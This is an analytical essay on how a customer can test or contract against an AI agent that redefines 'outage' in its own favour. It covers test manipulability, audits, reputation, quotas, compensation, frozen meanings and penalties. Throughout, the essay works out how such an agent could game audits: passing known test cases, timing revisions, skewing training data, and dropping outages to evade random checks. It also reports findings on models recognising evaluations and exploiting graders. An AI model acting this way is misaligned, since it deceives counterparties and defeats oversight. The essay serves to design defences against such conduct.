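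Economists and statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which self-declared experts try to pass a test of knowledge they may not have. Their results are mostly discouraging for the tester. But A's task is harder than the expert's in one respect, because A has to pass the test and still end up better off.

### Passing a test of knowledge without any

Suppose a forecaster claims to know the probability of rain on each day. The tester sees only the forecasts and the weather. A common check is *calibration*, which requires rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and similarly for every other figure.

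Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will eventually pass this check. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it, whatever the weather turns out to be, by choosing the forecasts partly at random. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts both results.

The forecaster has to choose at random. If the forecasts followed a fixed rule, it might rain on exactly the days when the rule gave less than 50 per cent, and the forecaster would fail badly. Picking at random between figures just below and just above 50 per cent avoids this, because the weather can't be made to match a choice that nothing determines in advance.

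This weakens one of B's better ideas, asking A for forecasts before each retraining. If B checked only the forecasts' calibration, A could pass without having learned anything about its servers.

Other tests of forecasts have the same weakness. Sandroni generalised the result in 2003, and *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) summarises it. For any test that runs for a finite time and uses only the expert's forecasts and the outcomes, if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass, a completely uninformed one can find a way to be likely to pass too.

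For example, suppose A has to state how likely each of ten data centres is to be the next to fail, and B fails A if the next failure is at the one A rated least likely. An informed A who answers honestly fails the test at most 10 per cent of the time, since the least likely of ten possibilities can't have a probability above 10 per cent. An ignorant A can pick a data centre at random and say it is slightly safer than the other nine. Whichever one fails next, the chance that A picked it is 10 per cent, which is no more than the test allows an honest, informed A.

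Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, sketch the general argument as a game between the expert and an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the true probabilities, and the expert chooses a way of picking theories at random. The expert's score is the chance of passing, which Nature tries to keep low. If the expert could see Nature's choice first, the expert would report it and pass at least 95 per cent of the time, as the test guarantees for honest experts. By the minimax theorem, the order of play in such a game doesn't matter under certain technical conditions. The expert therefore has a random strategy that does almost as well without seeing Nature's choice.

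So the tester's promise to honest experts also lets ignorant ones pass. A tester could avoid this by failing honest experts more often, but B has good reasons not to.

Two limits of the theorems help B. First, they prove that a winning strategy exists without showing how to find it, and Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. Second, they allow the truth to be anything. Molavi's theorem about an agent's private changes of belief relied heavily on a similar ignorance in the tester.

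### Tests that an ignorant expert cannot be sure to pass

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that escapes the result. Before any data arrive, the expert hands over a complete theory, including what it would forecast after events that may never happen. The tester has a fixed list of infinite sequences of wet and dry days, and every possible finite run of weather is the start of some sequence on the list. For each sequence, the tester uses the theory to calculate how long the real weather would have to match it before the match became very improbable. If the theory is that every day is wet with probability 1/2, for example, a match of ten days has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The theory fails if the weather keeps producing improbable matches, however strictly the tester defines "very improbable".

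The true theory passes this test with probability 1. But no matter how an ignorant expert randomises, there are sequences of weather on which they are certain to fail.

An AI system can take such a test more easily than a person can. B could give a frozen copy of A's model invented histories and record its forecasts, but no human expert could say what they would predict after every possible year of weather. The test also needn't run forever. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a version that rejects a theory after finitely many days, with a small risk of rejecting an honest expert.

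However, the test would do little for B in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail it, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also point out that, whatever the test, an expert who lists a finite number of ways the world might work can randomise so as to be almost sure of passing, whichever of them is true. An A that could name a hundred plausible patterns of server failure would therefore be very likely to pass if one of them was right.

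Calling a test "nonmanipulable" claims little, as a test that Pomatto and colleagues use in a proof shows. The tester picks one sequence in advance, such as rain every day, and rejects a theory if the weather starts with a run of rain that the theory gave less than a 5 per cent chance. A theory that gives each day a 1/2 probability of rain is rejected after five wet days. An expert who randomises among finitely many theories will fail if it rains for long enough, so the expert can't be sure of passing, and the test counts as nonmanipulable. But in most climates an expert who knew nothing would almost never fail.

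Restricting what the expert may claim is more promising. Pomatto and colleagues start from a set of theories that includes some on which data might never produce agreement. If the expert may announce any theory in the set, every test of the kind they study that protects honest experts can be manipulated. But a test that cannot be manipulated exists when the expert may announce only opinions that would converge with any compatible opinion given enough data.

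Sandroni and Shmaya examine a narrower restriction, in which everybody knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Rain would then behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. They construct a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure to pass if the data are endless. With any finite amount of data, an ignorant expert can still be sure to pass. This is surprising, because a long run of data reveals the bias very precisely. It is probably because the expert forecasts one day at a time, and so can start with a guess and correct it using the early results.

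B can prevent that by making A commit to a single number. Suppose A defends its revision by stating the share of slow incidents in which customers lose orders, and B checks the claim against the next 1,000 slow incidents. B fails A if the claim is off by more than 4 percentage points. If the true share is 40 per cent and the incidents are independent, an A that knows the share will pass about 99 per cent of the time. An A that doesn't know it and picks a number at random between 0 and 100 will pass about 8 per cent of the time, and no other way of guessing would guarantee a much higher pass rate.

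The test works because A made a narrow claim that later data could refute, and couldn't adjust it afterwards. B couldn't check a claim such as "slow services are a different kind of thing from outages". But an opportunist may know the true share. The theorems concern experts who lack knowledge, whereas A's fault, if it has one, is that it uses its knowledge selectively.

### What an opportunist gives up in order to pass

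The expert in these models wants only to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract in which a tester pays for a theory and imposes a penalty larger than the payment if the theory fails. Suppose the payment is 100, the penalty is 500 and an honest expert fails 5 per cent of the time. The honest expert expects 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 75. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant expert can count on about the same amount and will also sign. If it is nonmanipulable, the ignorant expert might face certain failure and lose 400. An expert who judges the contract by its worst case would then refuse it, though a bolder one might not.

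The payment in that contract is the same for every theory that passes, but A's reward depends on which revision it gets through. If the only revisions that pass are ones that hardly reduce its bill, B has little to complain about, even if A passes every time. B should therefore ask how much A can save without failing:

cap on A's gain = the largest value, among revisions that pass, of (saving − cost of passing)

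A can pass the prediction test, for example, by drawing the line between slow and failed services at 90 per cent of requests, but not at 99. The test is therefore manipulable, but it reduces A's saving from 1,900 to 1,200, even though it never detects the manipulation.

How much an opportunist can gain while passing a test of direction depends on whether B counts the revisions that favour A or adds up what they save A. Suppose B objects if nine or more of ten revisions favour A. An opportunist that knows this can make eight revisions that save it 1,200 each and two that cost it 10 each, and keep 9,580. If B instead objects when the ten revisions together save A more than 1,000, A can keep at most 1,000 however it arranges them. But an honest A that was correcting a one-sided error would then fail too. Quotas have the same drawback.

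A can pass a timing test by waiting. Suppose a slowdown that affects all 400 customers happens about four times a year and costs A 40,000 if it counts as an outage. If A waits 90 days after one of these before narrowing the term, it pays for that incident and, on average, one more. A pays this substantial sum once, but the savings continue for years. A can also narrow the term before any costly incident, which may cost it nothing if it already knows that it will mostly be paying credits. Acting early is riskier for a company that pays and collects similar amounts, because it can't tell which reading will be profitable.

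To pass the consistency test, A must give up whatever it gained from the old meaning elsewhere. Losing the credits it could claim from C reduces A's gain by a third if B is its only customer, but hardly at all if A has 400 customers.

The provenance test is probably the most expensive to pass honestly. If A has to train on a representative sample without a reward for low payouts, it gives up about 800 of the 1,100 that it saved in the retraining example. It could falsify the records instead, but it would risk discovery and need the co-operation of whoever keeps them.

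Passing all the tests with the same revision is usually harder than passing any one of them. The table lists invented options for A, each of which passes every test except the one named. It leaves out the direction test, which applies to a series of revisions.

| Possible revision | Saving on B's contract | Test that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Count only near-total failures as outages | 1,900 | Prediction |
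| Use the narrow meaning only where A pays | 1,200 | Consistency |
| Narrow the term just after a costly incident | 1,000 | Timing |
| Leave harmful slow incidents out of the training data | 800 | Provenance |
| Narrow the term only as far as the full data support | 300 | None |

A could save 1,200 if B used only the prediction test, and 1,900 if B used only one of the other three tests. With all four, A can save 300, which an honest reviser would have saved too.

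Preparing for one test can also make another harder to pass. If A prepares a narrow version early to avoid suspicious timing, the training record will show that the version existed before the evidence for it. A can add a few revisions that cost it money, but those revisions have to predict well, and A has to apply them in its other contracts.

The weak point in this reasoning is that B doesn't know A's options. If A can search thousands of possible revisions, it may find one that passes everything and saves far more than 300. An informed opportunist also has an advantage over an ignorant one, because it may know of several sound discoveries and can choose which to adopt.

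Using more tests also creates more false alarms. If four independent tests each fail 5 per cent of honest revisers, about 19 per cent of honest revisers will fail at least one. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, B would have to make each test lenient enough to fail only about 1.3 per cent of honest revisers, and A could then drift further on each test without failing it.

### Secret and random test cases

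If A knows which incidents are test cases, it can keep its old verdicts on those and change the rest. The test would then show B no difference between the versions, but B would still lose its credits. The test cases could be kept secret or chosen at random, though the theorems give reason for caution about how much this adds.

Olszewski and Sandroni consider a tester who draws a test at random. The expert knows the odds of drawing each test but not which one was drawn. If the tests use only actual forecasts and outcomes, and pass an honest expert with probability one, drawing at random doesn't help the tester. The expert can randomise the forecasts so that, whatever the weather does, the tester is unlikely to have drawn a test that the expert fails. For almost any test the tester might draw, some weather would be certain to expose the expert, but that weather differs from one test to another.

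Hiding the odds as well would make the test somewhat harder to manipulate. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no single strategy can manipulate every test of this type, so an expert who has no idea which one to expect can't prepare for them all. B would struggle to keep the odds hidden over a long contract, because A would learn B's habits.

The result looks different if we ask how much A gains. Suppose B has a list of 40 incidents that were outages under the old meaning. After A commits to its verdicts, an arbitrator examines 10 of the 40, drawn at random. If A has dropped any of those 10, it has to pay all the credits it withheld. Otherwise, it keeps the savings. A knows the whole procedure except which incidents the arbitrator will draw.

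| Outages that A drops | Saving if undetected | Chance of escaping detection | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| 3 | 300 | 41% | 123 |
| 5 | 500 | 22% | 108 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 0.4% | 6 |

A does best by dropping 3, and gains 123 on average. Cheating remains profitable unless B adds a penalty beyond repayment, but the audit removes more than nine-tenths of the 1,500 that A could have saved by dropping 15.

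Secrecy is less help to B in judging A's motives. The audit reliably shows that A has departed from the old meaning, but an honest A would also depart from it after discovering something about slow services. B still gets an accurate record of the change and can apply the other tests to it.

Secrecy also lets B choose incidents that make A look bad, or quietly discard a sample that made A look good. A third party could draw the cases instead. B could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list beforehand, so that A can later confirm that B hasn't changed it. B can use each secret case only once, since A will know about it afterwards.

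Incidents from A's ordinary work avoid some of these difficulties. If the arbitrator selects them only after A has classified them, they weren't test cases at the time, so even an agent that is very good at recognising tests couldn't have identified them as such.

### Agents that notice tests

In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues judged that feigned agreement was probably beyond current systems. There was already evidence then that models can recognise an evaluation, and evidence has since appeared that agents try to find out how they are judged in a test.

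*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have observed both open-weight and proprietary models noticing signs that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open-weight models were better at this. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), an August 2026 report by the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI agents had worked together to learn how to exploit an automated system that evaluated their answers.

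Given these findings, B can't safely assume that A won't recognise an audit. The findings don't show that an agent can feign one meaning of a word throughout an audit and then act on another, and none of them involved agreed terms. Schoenegger and colleagues may still be right that the whole deception is too difficult, but recognising the audit now looks fairly easy for capable models.

A may not need to plan anything, either. Suppose its operator trains nine versions, runs B's published tests on each, discards those that fail and releases the cheapest of the rest. The released model passes the tests and saves money, although it has never represented the audit or intended to deceive anyone. The manipulation happened in the selection process. Evidence about what models notice is therefore of little use in assessing this route, and B's best protection is a test that the operator can't run in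 advance.

### Honest revisers who avoid the right revision

A strict test can also discourage honest revisions. If B becomes suspicious after several revisions in A's favour, an honest A that discovers another may keep quiet about it.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, built a model in which this kind of concern destroys the whole value of a relationship. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, restate it with a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers come one at a time and see which repairs earlier customers received, but not whether those repairs were necessary.

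Suppose the customer and an honest mechanic each gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one. Customers initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After five replacements in a row, the probability is 63 per cent, and after six it is 77 per cent. With these payoffs, a customer will hire the mechanic only if the probability is below about 67 per cent, so customers would stop hiring the mechanic after six replacements in a row.

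Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced five engines in a row, all of them necessary, and the next car also needs a new engine. Replacing it would drive away all future customers. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove the mechanic honest, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. In the version Wolitzky teaches at MIT (*Reputation in Markets*, 2024), a mechanic proven honest always finds customers. With the figures here, the honest mechanic prefers the tune-up if each future visit counts for at least three-quarters as much as the one before it.

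The next customer can work out that after five replacements even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so the customer stays away. Five replacements are then enough to end the business, which gives an honest mechanic the same reason to avoid the fifth. The argument repeats for four, then three, until no customer ever comes, even if bad mechanics are very rare. Without the assumption that a proven mechanic always finds customers, the business can survive for a while, but Ely and Välimäki showed that its value to an honest mechanic falls towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

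A revision that favours A corresponds to a new engine. An honest A might suppress a sound revision because it would be the fifth in a row to lower its bill. To improve its record, it might also adopt an unsound one that costs it money. B would then have a less accurate term and a record of revisions that no longer reflected what A had learned. Wolitzky describes a related model by Morris in which an adviser cares much more about future influence than about the present decision. Honest and biased advisers then give the same advice, and the listener learns nothing from it.

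The comparison is imperfect, because a wrong repair hurts the customer, while an unsound revision in B's favour gives B extra credits. B is worse off only if the inaccuracy harms it in another way. For example, A might raise its prices to cover credits for harmless incidents, or send engineers to the wrong failures.

Ely and colleagues show that the effect persists even when customers learn whether earlier repairs worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. So B can't rely on prediction tests alone to reassure an honest A.

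Ely and colleagues found that mechanics who always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation, help only if customers have reason to think such mechanics are common enough. If both these mechanics and the bad ones are rare, they must far outnumber the bad ones to make a difference.

The length of the relationship matters more for A and B. Each motorist in the model visits once and gains nothing from helping to establish whether the mechanic is honest. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-term interests. B expects to deal with A for years, so it can tolerate a suspicious run of revisions if that keeps A willing to report what it finds. A's 400 smaller customers may be more like the motorists, particularly if they can leave at the end of any month and know little about A beyond its record.

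The model also depends on the mechanic having no way to win back lost customers. Once customers stop coming, nobody sees any more of the mechanic's repairs, so the customers can't learn that they were wrong to leave. A could avoid this by continuing to publish its verdicts on public test cases, which the customers it has lost could check. But if A gave up nothing by issuing these verdicts, they would be weaker evidence than its earlier ones, which required a sacrifice.

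## Contract rules that make the motive matter less

B can limit what A gains from changing the meaning of "outage", rather than try to work out why A changed it. If a narrower concept saves A nothing, an opportunist has no reason to adopt it, and B has little reason to care about A's motive. The parties can agree on such limits when they sign, before either knows which revisions will come up. But most of these rules also reduce what an honest A gains from a sound revision.

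### Quotas on favourable revisions

A quota limits how many of A's revisions may favour A. The theory comes from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005), which studies how a group can decide well when each member's preferences are private. In its voting example, two people choose between two options, and each may care strongly or weakly. With only one decision, both will claim to care strongly. The paper therefore links many such decisions and sets a quota for each kind of claim. If people strongly prefer the second option a quarter of the time, each person must claim to do so in exactly a quarter of the decisions. An exaggerated claim then uses up one that would have been worth more elsewhere, so people do best by being as truthful as the quotas allow.

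The budget forces some lies, because a person's real preferences will rarely match the expected frequencies exactly. As the number of decisions K grows, the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and the results approach those of full honesty. The proof assumes that the decisions are independent copies of one problem, that each person's payoffs add up across them, and that the designer knows the true frequencies.

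In a comment on the published version, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected one step. According to the original theorem, people would tell as few lies as the quota allows, but this can be false when there are more than two possible reports. Suppose someone has to label one incident "severe", one "moderate" and one "minor", but two are really severe and one is moderate. Calling one severe incident "minor" would meet the quota with a single lie. If that lie would be much worse for the person, they may prefer to tell two, calling a severe incident "moderate" and the moderate one "minor". The corrected limit is the smallest possible number of lies multiplied by one less than the number of possible reports. The share of lies still shrinks to zero, so the theorem holds with this looser limit. With only two possible reports, such as "favours A" and "favours B", the original limit is still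 correct.

Suppose ten questions about the meaning of "outage" come up during the contract. The evidence supports A on about half of them, but only A can tell which. A settles each question by revising the definition, which lowers or raises its annual bill by the amount at stake. The quota allows at most five revisions in A's favour.

| Amounts at stake in the ten revisions | A's net gain with no quota | A's net gain with the quota |
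|---|---|---|
| 550 each | 5,500 | 0 |
| 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 | 5,500 | 2,500 |
| 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 900, and one of 40,000 | 44,500 | 41,500 |

When the stakes are equal, the quota removes A's whole gain. When they differ, as in the second row, A saves 4,000 by taking the five largest and loses 1,500 by conceding the five smallest.

The quota also doesn't make A's answers more accurate in this example. If the size of a stake has no connection with what the evidence supports, about half of A's ten answers will be wrong, just as if A had settled all ten in its own favour. Like the budget in the voting example, the quota reveals which decisions matter most to A, but B wanted to know what the evidence supports. A will follow the evidence only if right answers are worth enough to it, perhaps because its engineers use the same concept. Even if each right answer is worth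 an extra 200 to A, it will still prefer an unsound revision to a sound one when its stake in the unsound one is more than 200 larger.

The quota fails almost entirely when one stake is very large. In the last row, A gives up 3,000 of its 44,500, about 7 per cent. Jackson and Sonnenschein's budget works because every decision is a copy of the others, but here no number of small concessions will make up for a single stake of 40,000. A cap on the total saving would prevent this, but it would also block honest corrections of one-sided errors.

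An honest A would also lose some sound revisions by chance. If ten independent revisions each have an even chance of favouring A, more than five will favour it 38 per cent of the time. On average, A would have to abandon 0.6 sound revisions, or about 6 per cent of the ten. With 1,000 revisions the share falls to about 0.6 per cent, but at one revision a month, making that many would take 83 years.

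Linking more revisions doesn't help if they depend on each other. Suppose one discovery about slow services settles all ten questions the same way. A then has either ten sound revisions in its favour or none, and it loses a quarter of its revisions to the quota on average, however many the parties link.

Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, studied a related problem in which an agent repeatedly asks for something it always wants. Only the agent knows whether the benefit exceeds the cost of providing it, and the benefit is correlated over time. The best possible rule gives the agent an adjustable budget of requests granted "no questions asked". Decisions are efficient at first, but eventually the agent either always gets what it asks for or never gets it again, whatever it reports. Efficiency falls as the agent's needs become more persistent. The facts about A's servers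 probably persist too, because slow services that are harmless this month will usually be harmless next month.

B also has to know how often honest revisions favour A. If the true rate is 70 per cent, a quota of five in ten will block at least one sound revision 85 per cent of the time, and an honest A will lose about two on average. With more revisions, the loss stays at 20 per cent of the total because the quota is too low. If the true rate is 30 per cent, an opportunist can add about two unjustified revisions in its own favour without exceeding the quota.

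Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated how much such errors matter when a doctor prescribes one of three drugs under a quota. With 200 patients and a correct quota, at most 10 per cent of patients on average get the wrong drug. With very many patients and a quota that underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent do. Small errors in a quota therefore do little harm, but B's error could easily be 20 points. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no rule without payments can improve on the quota's guarantee.

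### Compensating the counterparty

Unlike Ball and Kattwinkel's doctor, A and B can pay each other. Their contract can therefore let A redefine "outage" whenever it likes, as long as A compensates B for any loss the change causes.

Suppose the new concept saves A 1,200 a year in credits and is worth another 500 to its engineers. A gains 1,700 if it owes B nothing for the change, and 500 if it must compensate B for the lost credits, so it wants the change either way. If the saving were the only benefit, compensation would leave A with no gain, and it would probably not bother to retrain. B can therefore learn something about A's motive by seeing whether A still wants the change when compensation cancels the saving. But this inference fails if A benefits elsewhere. For example, if only B's contract includes the rule, A could pay B 1,200 and still save 478,800 on its other 399 customers.

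The parties also have to decide how to calculate B's loss. A fixed payment of 1,200 a year is simple, but A may know more than B about future incidents. If A plans to move to cheaper servers, the number of slow incidents that no longer count might rise from 15 to 30. If the number of added incidents stayed at 3, B would lose 2,700 but receive only 1,200. A would also have less reason to prevent slowdowns, since an additional slowdown would cost A nothing. Recalculating the loss every year avoids both problems, but the parties then need to know how the old concept would have classified each new incident.

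Full compensation can be hard on an honest A. If the old concept counted incidents that harmed nobody, A has to keep paying for that mistake and has little reason to look for others. The parties could give A a reason by letting it keep half of the saving, but this would also pay an opportunist 600 a year for a revision with no merit.

The rule should apply in both directions. If A must compensate B for revisions that lower what A owes but gets nothing back for revisions that raise it, A will avoid discovering incidents that it ought to have counted. When B pays A back for the additional outages, A owes the same total as it would have under the old concept.

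### Old meaning for old duties

The parties can get the same result more directly by keeping the old concept in force for existing duties. A uses the new concept for repairs, forecasts and new contracts, and the old one for B's credits until the contract ends or B agrees to a change. Some loan contracts have a similar rule, called "frozen GAAP" after the generally accepted accounting principles used in the United States. The borrower checks its covenants under the accounting rules in force when it signed, even if it now prepares its public accounts differently.

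A's recorded verdicts are enough to settle past incidents. To classify new ones, the parties need the old model itself or an arbitrator who compares each new incident with the recorded ones. They should also keep the old model's instructions, settings and data sources, because a less sensitive monitoring system would lower the count even if the model stayed the same.

The main drawbacks for an honest A are having to run two systems and accept the old model's mistakes. Those mistakes may become more common as the world changes. For example, if A installs a new type of server, the old model may have to classify failures unlike any in its training data, and its answers could be close to arbitrary. The contract could have an arbitrator decide such cases. It should also specify who decides whether a failure is new, because otherwise A could use the exception to avoid the old meaning.

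Many companies cannot keep an old model because they rent it from a provider. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the public documents and terms of five providers and one hosting platform in October 2026. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes, and every contract reserved the right to change or discontinue the service.

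The providers' other documents did state notice periods for retiring models, ranging from none to six months. But the providers can edit those documents at any time. OpenAI and Mistral stated six months for their generally available models, but each gave only three months' notice for a model that Facchini had tested. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't say whether either reason applied.

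Renting a fixed version of an AI model helps less than it sounds. Four providers offered version names that were meant to keep referring to the same model. Only Anthropic promised this unconditionally, and its promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini version to its successor, and announced this only in a changelog.

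Facchini also asked models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same version name. The cause can't be determined from the study, but the result suggests that B should rerun the test cases on A's "frozen" model from time to time.

The review of the contracts is limited because one person classified the passages, with help from a language model, and because large customers may negotiate better terms in private. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also avoids the problem, because it decides when the model changes. A and B could use such a model for the credits and leave a copy with a third party, so that A doesn't promise B stability that A's own supplier hasn't promised A.

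### Justifying the change and restating the past

Accounting rules let companies change their methods but require them to explain why. Under the international standard IAS 8, a company may change an accounting policy voluntarily only if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. The company must normally restate earlier figures as if it had always used the new policy, and disclose its reasons and the amounts involved. American rules require a company to justify a new method as preferable. The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires listed companies to file a "preferability letter", in which the auditor judges whether the new method is preferable.

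A similar clause would require A to explain its new concept, obtain an independent opinion and recalculate past bills. B would then see that the same 1,000 incidents cost A 4,000 under the old concept and 2,800 under the new one. Without those figures, B might think its credits had fallen because the service had improved. Complying would take an honest A fairly little work, since a model can reclassify an old log far more easily than a company can redo its accounts.

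Restatement makes the change visible but does not stop it. A could disclose everything and still pay B 1,200 less, so the clause works best with compensation or with keeping the old meaning. Requiring a justification is also weak by itself. An opportunist can usually find a respectable reason, and language models trained under a slanted reward have produced arguments for the conclusions the reward favoured. An auditor's letter adds an outside opinion, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. SEC staff guidance also allows auditors to rely on management's business judgement and plans when no authority has established which method is preferable.

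A could exploit another gap in IAS 8. Companies must restate past results when they change a policy, but not when they change an estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay. A change that is hard to classify counts as a change of estimate. A could therefore avoid a restatement by measuring failed requests more leniently instead of redefining "outage". B should ask for a restatement whenever any change alters the verdicts on the test cases.

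### Reading doubts against the drafter

Courts sometimes resolve an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. If A wrote the contract and "outage" could reasonably include slow services, the rule would count slow services as outages. A then can't profit by leaving a term vague and settling the doubtful cases later. A also loses if it uses a new theory to make a clear case look doubtful, as in Aberdein's objection, because the rule resolves each new doubt in B's favor.

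If every unclear case goes to B, even an honest A will owe credits for some incidents that neither party meant to cover, and will probably raise its prices or write longer contracts. The rule also gives B a reason to exaggerate doubts about terms that both sides understood well when they signed.

Courts use the rule cautiously. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a last resort, for terms that remain ambiguous after the ordinary methods of interpretation. It also has little force when both parties negotiated the wording. A and B may have written "outage" into the contract together, while A alone trained the model used to classify outages. Their contract could therefore require doubts to be resolved against the party that controls the classifier, regardless of who wrote the text.

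### Penalties and floors

A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In the earlier audit of 10 outages drawn at random from 40, A could still gain by dropping a few. A penalty of 300, on top of repaying the withheld credits, would leave A no better off on average, however many it dropped. For a single outage, A would have a 75 per cent chance of saving 100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 300, so its expected gain would be zero.

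That penalty would also hit an honest A that had adopted a better concept. B can avoid this by penalising only undeclared changes. An honest A can then easily escape the penalty by declaring its change, and an opportunist has to do the same and face the other rules.

The size of the penalty matters. The extra capital that banks had to hold after repeated underestimates was small compared with what they saved by changing their models. But B can't set the penalty as high as it likes, because English courts won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, and American courts generally require the agreed sum to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. A court might not enforce a charge of 300 for a missing credit of 100, although B could argue that the charge reflects the low chance of catching A.

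Bank regulators also limit how far a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, completed reforms in 2017 that require a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure the standard formulas give. Regulators use risk-weighted assets to set required capital, so a bank gains nothing by lowering its modelled figure below this floor.

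For A and B, the standard formula might count every incident that lasts more than five minutes. If it counts 40 outages, worth 4,000, the same percentage gives a floor of 2,900. A would pay 2,900 whether its model counted 28 outages or 21. Nobody has to judge A's concept or motives, and B can calculate the floor without seeing the model.

The formula is crude, though. If most incidents over five minutes really are harmless, an honest A will overpay, and a more accurate model won't reduce its bill once the floor applies. The rule also doesn't limit smaller revisions, because A can still save up to 1,100 without reaching the floor. If A's systems also measure how long each incident lasts, B needs its own measurements to check the formula.

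### Proposals for agents that negotiate meanings

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols that AI agents use to communicate. Most had increasingly mature methods for delivering messages and defining their format, but few ways for agents to clarify a request, establish a shared context or check that they meant the same thing. Developers have to handle meaning in prompts and application code instead. Two agents can therefore exchange a correctly formatted message about an "outage" and bill for it differently because they define the word differently.

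*Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for agents to agree on meanings and then hold them fixed. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it describes a possible direction without reporting any tests.

In the draft's workflow, each agent first states the concepts that its data format assumes. The agents then discuss their differences in ordinary language, using examples, reference vocabularies and, if necessary, a human expert. If one agent lacks a concept that the other uses, it should preferably add the concept to its own ontology and record the addition. Once the agents agree, they generate a translator, a piece of code that converts records from one format to the other. The translator applies fixed rules instead of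 using a language model to interpret each message.

This would give A and B a useful form of the old meaning. Retraining A's model would not change the translator's rules, and a model provider could not retire the translator. A could still change the incident records fed into it, so B would need to check those separately.

However, Janz and colleagues treat disagreement about meaning mainly as a technical problem. They warn that an adversary could mislead the agents with false descriptions, and they require authorisation and an audit trail for changes to an agent's ontology. They don't discuss what happens when one of the negotiating agents gains from a particular translation. The workflow can also start again when either side changes its data format, so A could reopen the meaning of "outage" by adding a category for degraded service to its incident records. The draft has no rule for which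 meaning applies to existing duties in the meantime. The renegotiation rule of Schoenegger and colleagues favours the more entrenched agent, regardless of who gains.

The draft's default test would also miss the change that matters to B. It translates a record into the other format and back, then checks that the result matches the original. Suppose the translator turns B's "outage with slow responses" into A's "degraded service", and then back into "outage with slow responses". The translation passes, even if A's billing system pays nothing for degraded service. Janz and colleagues note the general problem that agreement on what a term means doesn't settle how a system uses it. For a contract, the test should also compare what A owes before and after translation.

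B could adopt the workflow and add that comparison of bills, along with a rule that the existing translator governs existing duties until both parties approve a new one. The draft already asks agents to record the evidence behind each decision, so B would also have a dated account of what each side thought "outage" meant. That account would be most useful if the agents wrote it before either knew which reading would benefit its side financially.
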